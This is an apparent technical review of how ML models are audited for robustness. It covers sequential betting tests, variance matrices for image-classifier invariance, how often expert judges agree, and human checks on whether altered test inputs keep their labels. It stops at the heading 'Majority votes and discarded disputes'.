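A tester who fixes 20 random cases in advance can reject after five failures, but a betting auditor who reaches the twentieth case without having rejected needs six. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary when a test has a maximum length. Stopping early can more than offset the need for extra evidence. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error held to 5%. The best test with a fixed number of flips needs 280. A sequential test that tracks the same kind of stake, and also stops without rejecting if the stake falls to 0.05, needs an average of about 138 flips if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

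Zhou and colleagues also try three more flexible versions. One replaces the fixed alternative of 70% with an estimate updated from earlier results. Another divides the initial stake among many possible starting points, so that poor bets made while the auditor is still learning reduce only part of it. The third combines both changes.

Betting corrects for multiple comparisons only if the auditor carries a single stake through all the subgroups. With 108 subgroups, the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%. If the auditor instead starts a new stake of 1 for each subgroup and reports any subgroup whose stake reaches 20, the expected number of false positives can again be as high as 5.4.

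Ramdas and Wang explain that a second team can also follow up an inconclusive result with new data and multiply its stake by the first team's, even if the first result prompted the follow-up. Two teams with stakes of 4 and 6 could therefore reject together, at 24, although neither could alone. They could not validly run separate audits and report only the larger stake.

### What a pass requires

Zhou and colleagues prove three theorems about the two null hypotheses. The most important for testers is that, before the budget of m cases is spent, no valid test can certify a pass with a probability higher than its false-positive rate. An auditor who has found nothing after 30 of 40 cases might still find a failure mode at the 31st. The results up to then could be identical to those of an auditor who will never find one, so no calculation can distinguish the two.

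Once the budget is used up, the auditor starts a second stake, betting that the model does better than the target. With a target of 90% and an alternative of 95%, each success multiplies this stake by 1.056 and each failure halves it, so it reaches 20 after 56 successes in a row. Whatever alternative the auditor chooses, reaching 20 takes at least 29 successes. Ten to 50 cases can therefore be enough to fail a model against a 90% target but will seldom be enough to pass one, because successes count toward a pass only after the budget is used up.

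Another theorem gives the condition under which a pass means that the model is robust. The auditor's strategy must eventually settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. The two null hypotheses then become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. With a weaker auditor, both can be false at once, because the model can have a failure mode that the auditor never finds. In that case, a pass is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

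Under the remaining theorem, the auditor can monitor both stakes against the same threshold of 20, without correcting for running two tests. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because the auditor cannot settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist. At most one of the two rejections can therefore be a mistake, so the overall chance of a mistake stays at 5%.

### The experiments

For the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They left the questions unchanged and simulated whether a model answered each one correctly, so they knew where the failures were. The target accuracy was 85%, and simulated accuracy in biology and physics always met it. In chemistry, simulated accuracy ranged from 25% to 40% in the version with the largest fault, from 60% to 77% in the version with the smallest, and from 92% to 96% in a version with no fault.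 They ran each setting 100 times with a budget of 40 cases and a maximum of 250.

The adaptive auditor was a program that retrained a set of small neural networks after each result to predict which questions the model would get wrong. It then sampled from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores. If no group of questions that large fell below the target, it explored more widely.

This auditor detected faults most often when combined with the most flexible version of the bet. An auditor given the fault's location in advance could reject the model after 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance did much worse. One, which sampled evenly across the known subject areas, frequently passed faulty models. Zhou and colleagues call such passes mathematically correct, since the model did pass that audit, but warn that readers may take them as evidence of robustness.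 When there was no fault, no method reported one and every method passed the model at a high rate, though the adaptive auditors needed substantially more cases to do so.

The same simulated model could fail one valid audit and pass another. The error guarantee holds for each auditor separately and does not ensure that auditors agree.

The second experiment used real output from a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gives 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts in 88% of comparisons overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the 83% target in 11 of them. Zhou and colleagues ran 40 repetitions with a budget of 40 comparisons and a maximum of 400.

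Again the most flexible bet detected the problem most often, and it needed the fewest comparisons apart from an auditor told in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor was not told the accuracy of any category, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often. The correlation between how often it sampled a category and the model's accuracy there was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. These results are better evidence of practical use than the simulated answers, though they come from a single system at one medical centre.

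### What the method leaves to the tester

The tester still has to choose the target, the minimum subgroup size and the budget. Zhou and colleagues recommend setting them with experts in the field and trying a range of values when there is little information to guide the choice.

The method also assumes that each case is scored correctly. In the worked example, four failures in nine cases took the stake to 23. If one of those failures was a false alarm, the stake should have been about 6 and the auditor should have continued testing. A single scoring error can therefore decide the outcome of a short audit, and the 5% guarantee does not cover such errors.

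Hand-written cases are a further problem because the bets are fair only if the auditor names a subgroup and then draws from it at random, as the inputs occur in use. Someone who writes a sentence expecting the model to fail on it has not done that. Zhou and colleagues accept that auditors without existing data must generate their own cases, but say that the conclusion then applies to the auditor's way of generating them. A failure mode found this way may be rarer in use than the 5% minimum.

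None of the experiments used human auditors. The mathematics also applies to a person who declares each subgroup before drawing from it and counts every case, but the results cannot show whether testers under time pressure would follow those rules or how skilled they would be at the search. Zhou and colleagues list audits by people working with AI agents as future work.

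## Experts judging the same neural networks

Different choices of score and small samples can explain why two testers disagree, but not how often they do. Measuring that requires several people to judge the same models. Liao and various co-authors have run three such experiments on small image classifiers. In two of them, three specialists judged networks from pictures summarising how each network responds to changes in its input. In the third, two specialists judged networks once from a few random examples and once from a fuller summary, and agreed with each other far more often when they used the summary.

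### Building a variance matrix

The summary is a variance matrix, which compares the network's responses to each pair of transformations. A small one needs only three rotations, −15, 0 and 15 degrees, and two photographs. For each rotated copy, the network gives every possible label a confidence between 0 and 1, and the tester keeps the highest. Suppose the results are:

| | −15° | 0° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
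| Photograph A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Photograph B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The tester starts with one pair of rotations, say −15 and 0 degrees, and subtracts the second confidence from the first for each photograph. This gives −0.10 for A and 0.10 for B. The average of the two is zero, which would hide both changes, so the tester squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is 0.10. In symbols, the cell for rotations i and j is

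δ(i, j) = √( mean over all photographs x of [Sᵢ(x) − Sⱼ(x)]² )

where Sᵢ(x) is the highest confidence for photograph x after rotation i. The same steps give 0.16 for 0 and 15 degrees and 0.25 for −15 and 15 degrees. Liao and colleagues put the first rotation at the bottom left, as on a graph:

| | −15° | 0° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15°** | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| **0°** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| **−15°** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

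The diagonal is zero because each rotation matches itself. The largest values are in the two corners furthest from the diagonal, where the tester compares the two most different rotations.

The calculation ignores which label has the highest confidence. If a network is 90% confident that an upright photograph shows a dog and 90% confident that the tilted copy shows a cat, the difference in confidence is zero. A matrix built from confidences therefore shows how steady the network's confidence is, which can differ from how steady its answers are.

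### The full matrix and its patterns

The full grid uses 31 rotations, from −15 to 15 degrees in steps of 1, so it has 961 cells. For brightness and size, Liao and colleagues used 31 values from −30% to +30%. They coloured small differences dark blue and large ones yellow so that a person could view the grid as a picture.

They also measured responses inside the network. These networks process a picture in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The researchers measured the final confidences, the last convolutional layer (a layer that detects local patterns in the picture) and the convolutional layer before that. For each of the two inner layers, they made one matrix from the largest activation and another from the average. For the confidences they used only the largest, since ten confidences that add up to 1 always average 0.1. Each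 network therefore had five matrices.

In a regular matrix, the colour changes smoothly from blue to yellow with distance from the diagonal. A slow change means that the network tolerates rotation well. Liao and colleagues describe several irregular patterns too:

- One part of the matrix looks different from the rest. In a brightness test, this can mean that darkening a picture affects the network differently from brightening it.
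- Yellow patches appear at the middle of the edges. The two extreme tilts then differ more from the upright picture than from each other.
- The colour changes abruptly. The network may be handling one particular transformation badly.

One network had a regular matrix for its confidences but yellow patches in a matrix for its last convolutional layer. Two experts who each looked at a different one of these matrices could form different impressions of the network.

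The choice of test pictures mattered less. For the networks the researchers checked, the matrices looked much the same with a third of the test pictures as with all of them. An exception was a group of networks trained on batches of only eight pictures. A few test pictures produced extreme activations in these networks, which made the matrix jagged, and removing those pictures made it smooth. The networks had classified all of the removed pictures correctly, but with an average confidence of only about 0.23.

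### The guideline and the training records

The collection in *ML4ML* has 600 networks. 450 use VGG13bn, a standard design, and were trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other 150 are simple five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. Liao and colleagues varied the training and sabotaged some of it, for example by mislabelling pictures or including part of the test set in the training data ("data leakage").

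They expected people to read the matrices differently, especially when the images were unfamiliar. They therefore hired three professionals, each with at least seven years' experience, and gave them a written guideline. A network should count as invariant if:

1. its training covered the whole range under test, which for rotation meant at least −15 to 15 degrees;
2. the curves recorded during training show no obvious underfitting or overfitting (learning too little, or memorising the training data);
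3. all the relevant matrices look normal, with no large values, crosses or jagged patterns;
4. nothing unusual happened in training that would cast doubt on its invariance.

Only the third condition is about the matrices. For the others, the specialists had each network's training record, which included the range of rotations, the length of training and any sabotage. The same paper advises against relying on such records when testing a model, and the researchers did not use them to train their automated assessors.

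### Twelve networks with similar scores

Liao and colleagues chose the twelve networks mentioned earlier to show that one score is not enough. The networks have similar robust accuracies, between 64.3% and 68.0%, but their matrices look quite different. The table below lists each network with the specialists' majority verdict. It also gives a figure that is not in the paper, the share of correctly classified upright pictures that stayed correct at every angle (robust accuracy divided by upright accuracy).

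| Network | Upright accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share kept | Rotations in training | Other notes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.0% | 68.0% | 77.3% | ±45° | | Invariant |
| 35 | 88.0% | 67.2% | 76.4% | ±15° | Smaller training set | Invariant |
| 96 | 85.8% | 65.5% | 76.3% | ±90° | | Invariant |
| 17 | 89.1% | 67.7% | 76.0% | ±10° | 2,000 passes through the data | Not invariant |
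| 8 | 89.0% | 67.6% | 76.0% | ±20° | | Invariant |
| 13 | 89.4% | 67.4% | 75.4% | ±15° | | Invariant |
| 12 | 87.8% | 65.4% | 74.5% | ±15° | 3 passes through the data | Not invariant |
| 1 | 89.4% | 66.3% | 74.2% | ±15° | Extreme activations | Not invariant |
| 73 | 91.5% | 67.5% | 73.8% | ±5° | Some wrong labels | Not invariant |
| 61 | 88.1% | 64.3% | 73.0% | ±5° | Data leakage | Not invariant |
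| 85 | 89.8% | 65.3% | 72.7% | ±5° | Noisy data | Not invariant |
| 264 | 93.5% | 66.3% | 70.9% | None (size only) | Data leakage | Not invariant |

The best pass mark on robust accuracy reproduces only nine of the twelve verdicts, which supports the researchers' point about robust accuracy. But a pass mark of 75% on the share kept reproduces eleven, all except network 17's, so the results don't support the stronger claim that no simple formula would work. A good pass mark is easy to find after seeing the verdicts, especially with only twelve networks, so this rule would need testing on the rest of the collection.

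The training records predict the verdicts nearly as well. Someone who passed every network trained on tilts of at least 15 degrees, without looking at any matrix or score, would match the specialists on ten of the twelve networks. The exceptions are network 1, which had extreme activations, and network 12, which had very little training.

Network 17 is the hardest case. The specialists rejected it, although its confidence changed less under rotation than that of any other network in the table, as measured by the average of the squared cells in its matrix. They also rejected network 85, the next steadiest. They may have been right to ignore steadiness. A network that has gone through its training data 2,000 times may be very confident in almost every answer, right or wrong, and its confidence would then stay steady even when its answer changed. In any case, the guideline's rule on training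 range was enough to reject network 17.

The guideline did not determine every verdict. The majority passed network 35 even though the guideline lists its reduced training set as an anomaly, presumably because they thought this anomaly cast no doubt on the network's invariance. Network 1 might have passed if someone had first removed the few pictures that made its matrix jagged.

### How often the specialists agreed

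Liao and colleagues report kappa for each pair of specialists. They also give Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges.

| Judges | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Specialists 1 and 2 | 0.818 |
| Specialists 1 and 3 | 0.801 |
| Specialists 2 and 3 | 0.763 |
| All three (Fleiss) | 0.793 |

They describe this as between "good" and "excellent" by the standards of work on labelling text. Such grades are conventions, so it helps to convert kappa into a rate of disagreement. In the final labels, 286 of the 600 networks (48%) count as invariant. Two judges who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on about half of the networks. A kappa of 0.793 therefore means that two specialists disagreed on about 10% of the networks, with individual pairs ranging from 9% to 12%.

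The result hardly changes for the 150 networks the researchers used to study rotation in VGG13bn, 44% of which count as invariant. If the set were more lopsided, the same kappas would correspond to fewer disagreements. With 20% invariant, for example, two specialists would differ on about 7% of all networks.

With three specialists and two possible verdicts, every split has exactly one dissenter, so we can use the pairwise figures to calculate how often each specialist dissented. If the figures cover all 600 networks, the specialists disagreed about roughly 93 of them, and the final labels for those networks rest on two-to-one votes. Specialist 1 dissented on about 22, specialist 2 on about 33 and specialist 3 on about 38.

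The paper also compares each specialist with the majority and finds higher kappas, of 0.927, 0.890 and 0.871. These make the labels look more reliable than they are, because each specialist's own vote counts towards the majority. If three people gave verdicts by flipping coins, each would still match the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5.

### What the specialists looked at

The specialists shared a guideline but didn't all inspect the same layers. All three always looked at the matrix for the confidences. Specialists 1 and 2 also always looked at the last convolutional layer, while Specialist 3 did so only when the training record raised doubts that he or she could not settle from the confidences. All three looked at the layer before the last convolutional layer only if they were still undecided.

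Looking at the same layers seems to have made little difference to the specialists' agreement. Specialists 1 and 2, who did so, had the highest kappa, but the kappa for specialists 1 and 3 was only 0.017 lower. With 600 networks, the standard error of each figure is about 0.025, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

They also gave different reasons for looking inside the network. Specialist 1 looked at the last convolutional layer because other systems may reuse what the network computes there. Specialist 3 wanted to check that the invariance did not come only from the final layers. Both concerns are sensible, but the formal definition of invariance covers only the output. If a network's inner activations change a great deal under rotation but its answers stay the same, it is invariant by that definition and could still fail the guideline.

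The training records are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how consistently people read test results. Two specialists who knew the first condition and saw that a network's training had stopped at 10 degrees would both reject it without interpreting anything. If the records decided half of the verdicts in this way, and the specialists agreed on all of those, then they differed on about one in five of the remaining networks, compared with one in ten overall.

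The records also make the verdicts depend partly on how a network was made. A network whose design lets it handle rotation without seeing tilted pictures in training would fail the first condition, however well it did in the test.

### Backgrounds and a third grade

The first version of *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* used 250 networks trained to recognise nine classes of object. Liao and colleagues had three annotators grade each network as invariant, borderline or not invariant. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.651, 0.643 and 0.591, and Fleiss' kappa for all three annotators was 0.628.

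Liao reports in the thesis that 62 networks were graded invariant, 70 borderline and 118 not invariant. Annotators who graded at random in those proportions would agree on 36% of networks. A kappa of 0.628 therefore means that two annotators disagreed on about 24% of networks, compared with one in ten for the first collection.

Several things changed between the two studies, so it is hard to say which of them lowered agreement. One was the third grade, since kappa in its usual form counts a split between "invariant" and "borderline" as a full disagreement, just like a split between "invariant" and "not invariant". All three annotators said they were confident about most of their verdicts but less so about the borderline ones. Backgrounds may also be harder to judge than rotations. Agreement may also have fallen because few of the networks had been trained specifically to ignore the background,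 so the training record seldom held a simple fact that could decide a case. The annotators did know something about how the networks were built and trained, since one remarked that models trained on pictures with the background blacked out seemed more robust.

The annotators also said that their grades did not fully follow worst-case accuracy. When the researchers converted worst-case accuracy into grades and compared these with the annotators' majority vote, kappa was only 0.387. In the 2025 version, Liao and colleagues show four networks with the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy. The annotators failed two, called one borderline and passed one. One of the failed networks was highly confident in its wrong answers and seemed to rely on the background. The other had an abrupt patch in its matrix that might have been a sign of data leakage. The borderline network responded to a few test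 images very differently from the rest.

### The same annotators with different test images

The 2025 version also compares five ways of choosing the test backgrounds. Liao and colleagues had argued that people may not reach consistent decisions unless someone selects the test images systematically, and this comparison is their evidence. It measures the images' diversity by neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that they activate. The last column below converts each kappa into disagreements, assuming the mix of grades stays the same.

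| How the backgrounds were chosen | Neuron coverage | Fleiss' kappa | Two annotators differ on about |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.681 | 0.384 | 39% |
| Nearest to the original | 0.133 | 0.906 | 6% |
| Spread evenly over distances | 0.667 | 0.531 | 30% |
| By keywords from CLIP, an image-and-text model | 0.591 | 0.640 | 23% |
| By linked keywords (the researchers' method) | 0.652 | 0.649 | 22% |

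Changing the test images raised kappa from 0.384 to 0.906, a much larger difference than the one between the rotation and background studies. A reported kappa therefore depends on both the judges and the test, and the same people could look careless or reliable with different images.

Liao and colleagues attribute the low agreement on random backgrounds to randomness, because each draw of images produces a different pattern. They do not state in the main text whether the three annotators saw the same draw. If each saw a different one, the kappa of 0.384 reflects differences between the tests as well as between the annotators. If they saw the same one, the images must have been harder to interpret.

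The researchers combine the two measures into one score, with coverage as "recall" and kappa as "precision". Their own method scores highest, at 0.650, followed by CLIP at 0.615. Most of that lead comes from coverage, since the two methods' kappas are almost equal. Calling kappa "precision" is misleading, because precision normally means the share of positive results that are correct, which kappa does not measure.

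### Verdicts from a few examples

The specialists in the rotation study had a guideline and a shared set of pictures, so their kappas measure agreement under structured judgement. A short comparison in the thesis comes closest to measuring ad hoc testing. Liao asked two machine-learning professionals to judge the 600 networks without any training records, once by checking a few random examples and once with a new kind of variance matrix.

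*Automated Invariance Testing for Machine Learning Models Using Sparse Linear Layers* (Liao and Cheung, 2022) describes the method behind the new matrix and reports that it significantly improves agreement between judges. For each angle, the tester rotates all the pictures, runs them through the network and trains a simple classifier on the features the network computes. The training pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, so only the most useful features remain. If the network is invariant, roughly the same features should remain at every angle. Each cell of the matrix shows how much the remaining weights differ between two angles.

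The tester can also calculate an associativity score, which compares a classifier trained on all the rotations at once with one made by merging the separate classifiers, keeping the largest value of each weight.

| What the two professionals saw | Kappa | They differ on about |
|---|---|---|
| A few random examples | 0.195 | 40% |
| The sparse-layer results | 0.683 | 16% |
| The same, with the associativity score | 0.708 | 15% |

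The last column is again based on the assumption that 48% of the verdicts were "invariant". The improvement from the associativity score is about seven networks out of 600, which could be due to chance, but the improvement from the matrices is far too large to be explained that way.

This is the best evidence from experts that judging invariance by hand leads to inconsistent verdicts, though the low figure may simply be due to chance differences in which pictures each tester saw. Suppose that half of the networks keep their answer on 95% of tilted pictures and the other half on 85%. Two testers each look at ten random pictures per network and pass it only if they see no changes. Each tester then passes a better network about 60% of the time and a worse one about 20% of the time. If the two testers look at different pictures, their kappa will be about 0.17, even though they follow the same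 rule and make no mistakes.

A kappa of 0.195 is therefore about what one would expect from small samples alone. The comparison doesn't include testers who check hundreds of cases by hand, so it provides little evidence about how well they would agree. It also doesn't separate the effect of a standard format from the effect of having more evidence, because the matrices summarise the network's response to a large set of pictures at many angles. The professionals made every verdict themselves in all three conditions, so the gain in agreement did not depend on replacing them with a machine.

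Each of these experiments had two or three participants, and another three specialists might agree much more or much less. The standard error of 0.025 covers only chance differences between networks.

The networks were also small, and the researchers had trained them by 2022. The researchers could give their judges readings from any layer and, for the rotation study, a complete training history. Someone testing a commercial model over the internet usually has neither. Such a tester could build at most one of the rotation study's five matrices, the one for the confidences, and only if the provider discloses the confidences.

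## Human judgements of whether a change should matter

The specialists in these experiments judged how networks responded to a change. An invariance check also depends on an earlier judgement that the change does not affect the correct answer. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a photograph tilted by five degrees, but many testers now use images from generative models or sentences reworded with language models. These can accidentally change the correct answer, which causes false alarms. Several research groups have therefore asked people to check the changed inputs, and some also measured how often those people agreed.

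### Pictures from test generators

For an early large study, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) recruited 220 assessors through a website for small paid tasks. The assessors looked at pictures from five test generators, programs that produce altered inputs until the model under test gets some wrong. Two alter pixels directly, two use generative models to make new pictures, and one redraws digits as adjustable curves.

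The three tasks were handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each generator made 100 pictures for each digit task, and four of the generators also made 20 each for ImageNet. Every picture was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Two assessors saw each picture and either chose a label or said it did not belong to the task. A picture counted as valid if people could recognise it as something the model is meant to classify.

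The table averages the results over the generators. The kappas are not in the paper but follow from its counts.

| Task | Assessors agreed on validity | Kappa | Valid, where they agreed | Valid pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 0.61 | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 73% | 0.33 | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 88% | 0.47 | 88% | 93% |

House numbers are hard to read at low resolution even before anyone alters them, and the two assessors disagreed about more than a quarter of the pictures. The researchers discarded the disputed ones. If two testers had each relied on a different assessor, their test sets would have differed noticeably.

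A valid picture may also no longer match its label. People accepted 90% of the house-number pictures made by one generator, Sinvad, as valid, but only 9% of those valid pictures still showed a 5, the digit in their label. A tester who assumed that the label still applied would have counted all of them as model errors. These figures probably overstate the risk for ordinary transformations, because the generators search for pictures that the model does not classify as a 5, and turning the 5 into another digit is an easy way to produce one.

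Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators. Each uses a network that has learned to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures, and rejects any picture that the network rebuilds badly. The validators accepted 84% of the pictures and matched people's judgements of validity 78% of the time. Most of the pictures were valid, so a rule that accepted every picture would have matched people about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way.

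The two validators did badly because they measure how closely a picture resembles the training data and don't check whether its label has changed. They rejected many handwritten digits that people could read easily despite faint noise in the background. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including pictures that people found meaningless.

### Two annotators, similar totals

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) deals with mathematical proofs that a network will give the same answer to a whole region of similar sentences. Changed labels are a particular concern for this work because, if some sentences in the region should get a different answer, the proof guarantees that the network gets them wrong.

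In one study, networks had to recognise either medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Two annotators compared 290 original sentences with altered versions. Some alterations followed simple rules, such as swapping letters or deleting a word, and the rest were rephrasings by Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. For the questions about machines, the annotators judged that 88% and 85% of the rule-based alterations kept the label, but only 78% and 70% of the chatbot's rephrasings did.

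Of the 290 pairs, the first annotator accepted 87% (all but 38) and the second accepted 84% (all but 46). They could have disagreed on as few as 8 pairs, if the 46 included all of the 38, or as many as 84, if the two sets did not overlap.

Casadio and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which can be read on much the same scale as kappa. Agreement on whether a sentence had kept its label was only 0.29, so the annotators were often objecting to different sentences. The exact figure deserves some caution because the annotators recorded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. A correlation calculated from these codes treats "unsure" as further from "yes" than "no" is.

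Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. One annotator rated 57% of the rule-based alterations to the questions about machines as perfectly grammatical, and the other only 8%, because they differed on whether a spelling mistake counts as bad grammar. A line in the instructions saying whether it does would probably have closed much of that gap.

Labels are harder to settle with a definition. One original sentence, about a computer with emotions, contained the question "does that make you a computer or an actual human". The rephrasing replaced "you" with "it", which turned a question about the chatbot into one about computers in general. Both annotators rated the two sentences as close in meaning, yet both said that the label had changed, so ratings of similarity are not a reliable substitute for asking about the label.

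### An explanatory phrase that divided three annotators

The most detailed evidence comes from *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who tested whether language models that grade text notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They used two sets of edits. The first made a claim broader or stronger, for example by changing "some" to "all" or removing "may", so a good judge should change its verdict. The second changed only the wording, so the verdict should stay the same.

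One language model wrote the edits and another screened them, but people decided which set each edit belonged to, so that models would not be tested against other models' opinions. Three annotators independently read all 478 sentence pairs alongside the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original. They said whether one sentence claimed more than the evidence supported and, if so, which one, and they had to quote the words responsible. Before collecting any data, the researchers decided to drop any kind of edit on which two annotators agreed less than 75% of the time on average.

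Overall agreement was 85%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.776. The edits that should have changed nothing gave very uneven results:

| Edit | Pairs | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, such as bold or lists | 20 | 100% |
| More formal wording | 55 | 97.6% |
| Clauses in a different order | 23 | 97.1% |
| Padding with extra words | 59 | 68.9% |
| Elaboration | 33 | 40.4% |

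Chen and colleagues used raw agreement for the cut-off because kappa would have been misleading. The kappa for formal wording was only 0.324 despite almost complete agreement, because nearly every answer was "no change".

The last two kinds of edit, which both lengthen the sentence, failed for two reasons. The first was that the model that wrote them had added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something that the evidence doesn't contain. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 pairs, a majority of annotators said the edit had changed the claim. Three rewrites of the model's instructions failed to stop this, so the researchers had a program reject any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list. In a new batch of 46 pairs, the share fell to 10.9%.

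Agreement fell from 60.1% to 57.2% once the faulty edits were removed, although one would expect it to rise. The remaining disagreement came from one annotator, who said that an added explanatory phrase (such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" in place of "aerosols") changed the claim in 32 of the 46 pairs. The other two said so in only 3. One annotator disagreeing that often is enough to keep average agreement below 60%.

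Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same annotator agreed with the others 87.7% of the time on the main batch. The written instructions did not specify whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. The researchers later added a rule that it does not change the claim, but they did not revise the existing labels, and they dropped both kinds of edit. Cleaning the data removed real errors here, but more cleaning could not have resolved the remaining difference of interpretation.

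Annotators could also agree that an edit had failed. They agreed 85% of the time on edits meant to turn a single observation into a general rule, but only 26 of the 45 edits had the intended effect. On many of the others, they agreed that the claim was no broader than before.

The researchers tested seven language models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, on the surviving pairs. They set each model's threshold so that the model kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. They changed their verdicts more often when the edit made a claim broader (38.3%) than when it made a claim stronger (26.2%). The gap was about the same on pairs where all three annotators had agreed, so doubtful labels do not explain it.

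### Damaged video

People agree much more readily when a change only makes something harder to see. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, and checked whether damaging a video changed the correct answer. For each kind of damage, three annotators who did not know the original answers looked at 200 videos with their questions. They said whether each question was still answerable and, if so, answered it.

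| Change to the video | Still answerable | Majority chose the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 100% | 99.5% |
| Noise designed to fool models | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Garbled subtitles | 99% | 99.5% |
| Irrelevant captions | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading captions | 94% | 94.5% |

These results make the models' failures easier to interpret. When the researchers added random noise, GPT-5.1 lost about 20% of its correct answers to questions about what a video shows. People could still answer every question in the sample, so changed labels can't account for a loss of that size. The results for misleading captions need more careful interpretation, because the captions seem to have misled some people too.

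The audit compares the majority's answer with the original one and does not report how often the annotators agreed with each other. If each annotator independently gets 95% of the answers right, a majority of three will be right 99.3% of the time, even though any two of them may disagree on nearly 10% of the videos. The audit is good evidence that the labels still held after the change, but weaker evidence that a tester working alone would have made the same decisions.

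### Why some changes are harder to judge

Blur and formatting changes add no information about the question, and a person can check them by reading off the answer again. An elaboration adds content, so the annotator has to decide whether that content matters. A paraphrase may replace every word, which leaves more room for small shifts in meaning. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it should matter. Chen and colleagues point out that swapping one or two words can alter a claim that a rewritten paragraph would leave intact.

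Other recent studies mostly fit this pattern. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rated the output of several text tasks and agreed least on paraphrasing, at 0.70 to 0.77 on an index where headlines and translations scored around 0.88 or more. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), experienced programmers judged whether altered coding prompts had kept their meaning, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 despite clear definitions and practice rounds. Two students who judged edits to arguments for *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.57, apparently because one required a larger difference before calling something changed.

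But people sometimes agree about paraphrases. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators decided whether pairs of questions asked exactly the same thing, and their answers matched an automatic filter's in 92% to 98% of cases. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports raw agreement of 89% on whether altered prompts kept the information needed to answer them. In both studies, the annotators answered a narrow question. A reworded arithmetic problem, for example, has the same answer if the quantities and the question are the same, even if its tone changes.

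Whether a change is harmless depends on the task as well as the change. More formal wording is harmless when a model grades how well the evidence supports a claim, but not when it grades tone. Ratings of general quality therefore do not establish whether a change is harmless for a given task. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) collected 4,800 human ratings of eight text transformations and acknowledges that fluency and quality are only indirect evidence that the original labels still apply.

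Rewording the instructions can also change people's judgements. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the annotation guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the tasks were equivalent.

### Sending only the doubtful items to people

Checking every changed input by hand is slow. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a program that decides the clear cases and sends some of the rest to people. The program compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures, such as differences in pixels or texture. A classifier first learns from pictures that people have already labelled valid or invalid, then labels the remaining pictures for which its confidence is above a set threshold. When only doubtful pictures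 are left, a person labels a random batch of them, the classifier is retrained, and the process repeats.

They tested this on two collections. One came from a company that inspects power-grid equipment and had used a generative model to add snow, rain and fog to its photographs. The other consisted of small pictures of cars and other things from CIFAR10. The researchers tried 720 settings on each collection, and these are the best results at the two accuracy levels the company wanted:

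| Collection | Labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Errors among the program's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power grid | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

The last column is not in the paper. Overall accuracy includes the pictures that people labelled, and the experiment counts all of those as correct, so every error comes from the program. For the power-grid photographs, the program spares people a substantial amount of labelling. For CIFAR10, 99% accuracy requires people to label most of the collection, and the program still gets about one in 18 of its decisions wrong.

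The researchers simulated the person in the loop by looking up the stored label, so this simulated person never hesitated or made a mistake. For the power-grid photographs, those labels came from two people with about three hours of training, whose kappa was 0.69. The researchers discarded the roughly 13% of pictures on which the two disagreed. In real use those pictures would remain in the collection, and they could easily make up a large share of the doubtful ones. The method may therefore save less work, or be less accurate, than the table shows. It also can't make testers consistent on the pictures they do see unless they already agree on what counts as valid.

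### Majority votes and discarded disputes

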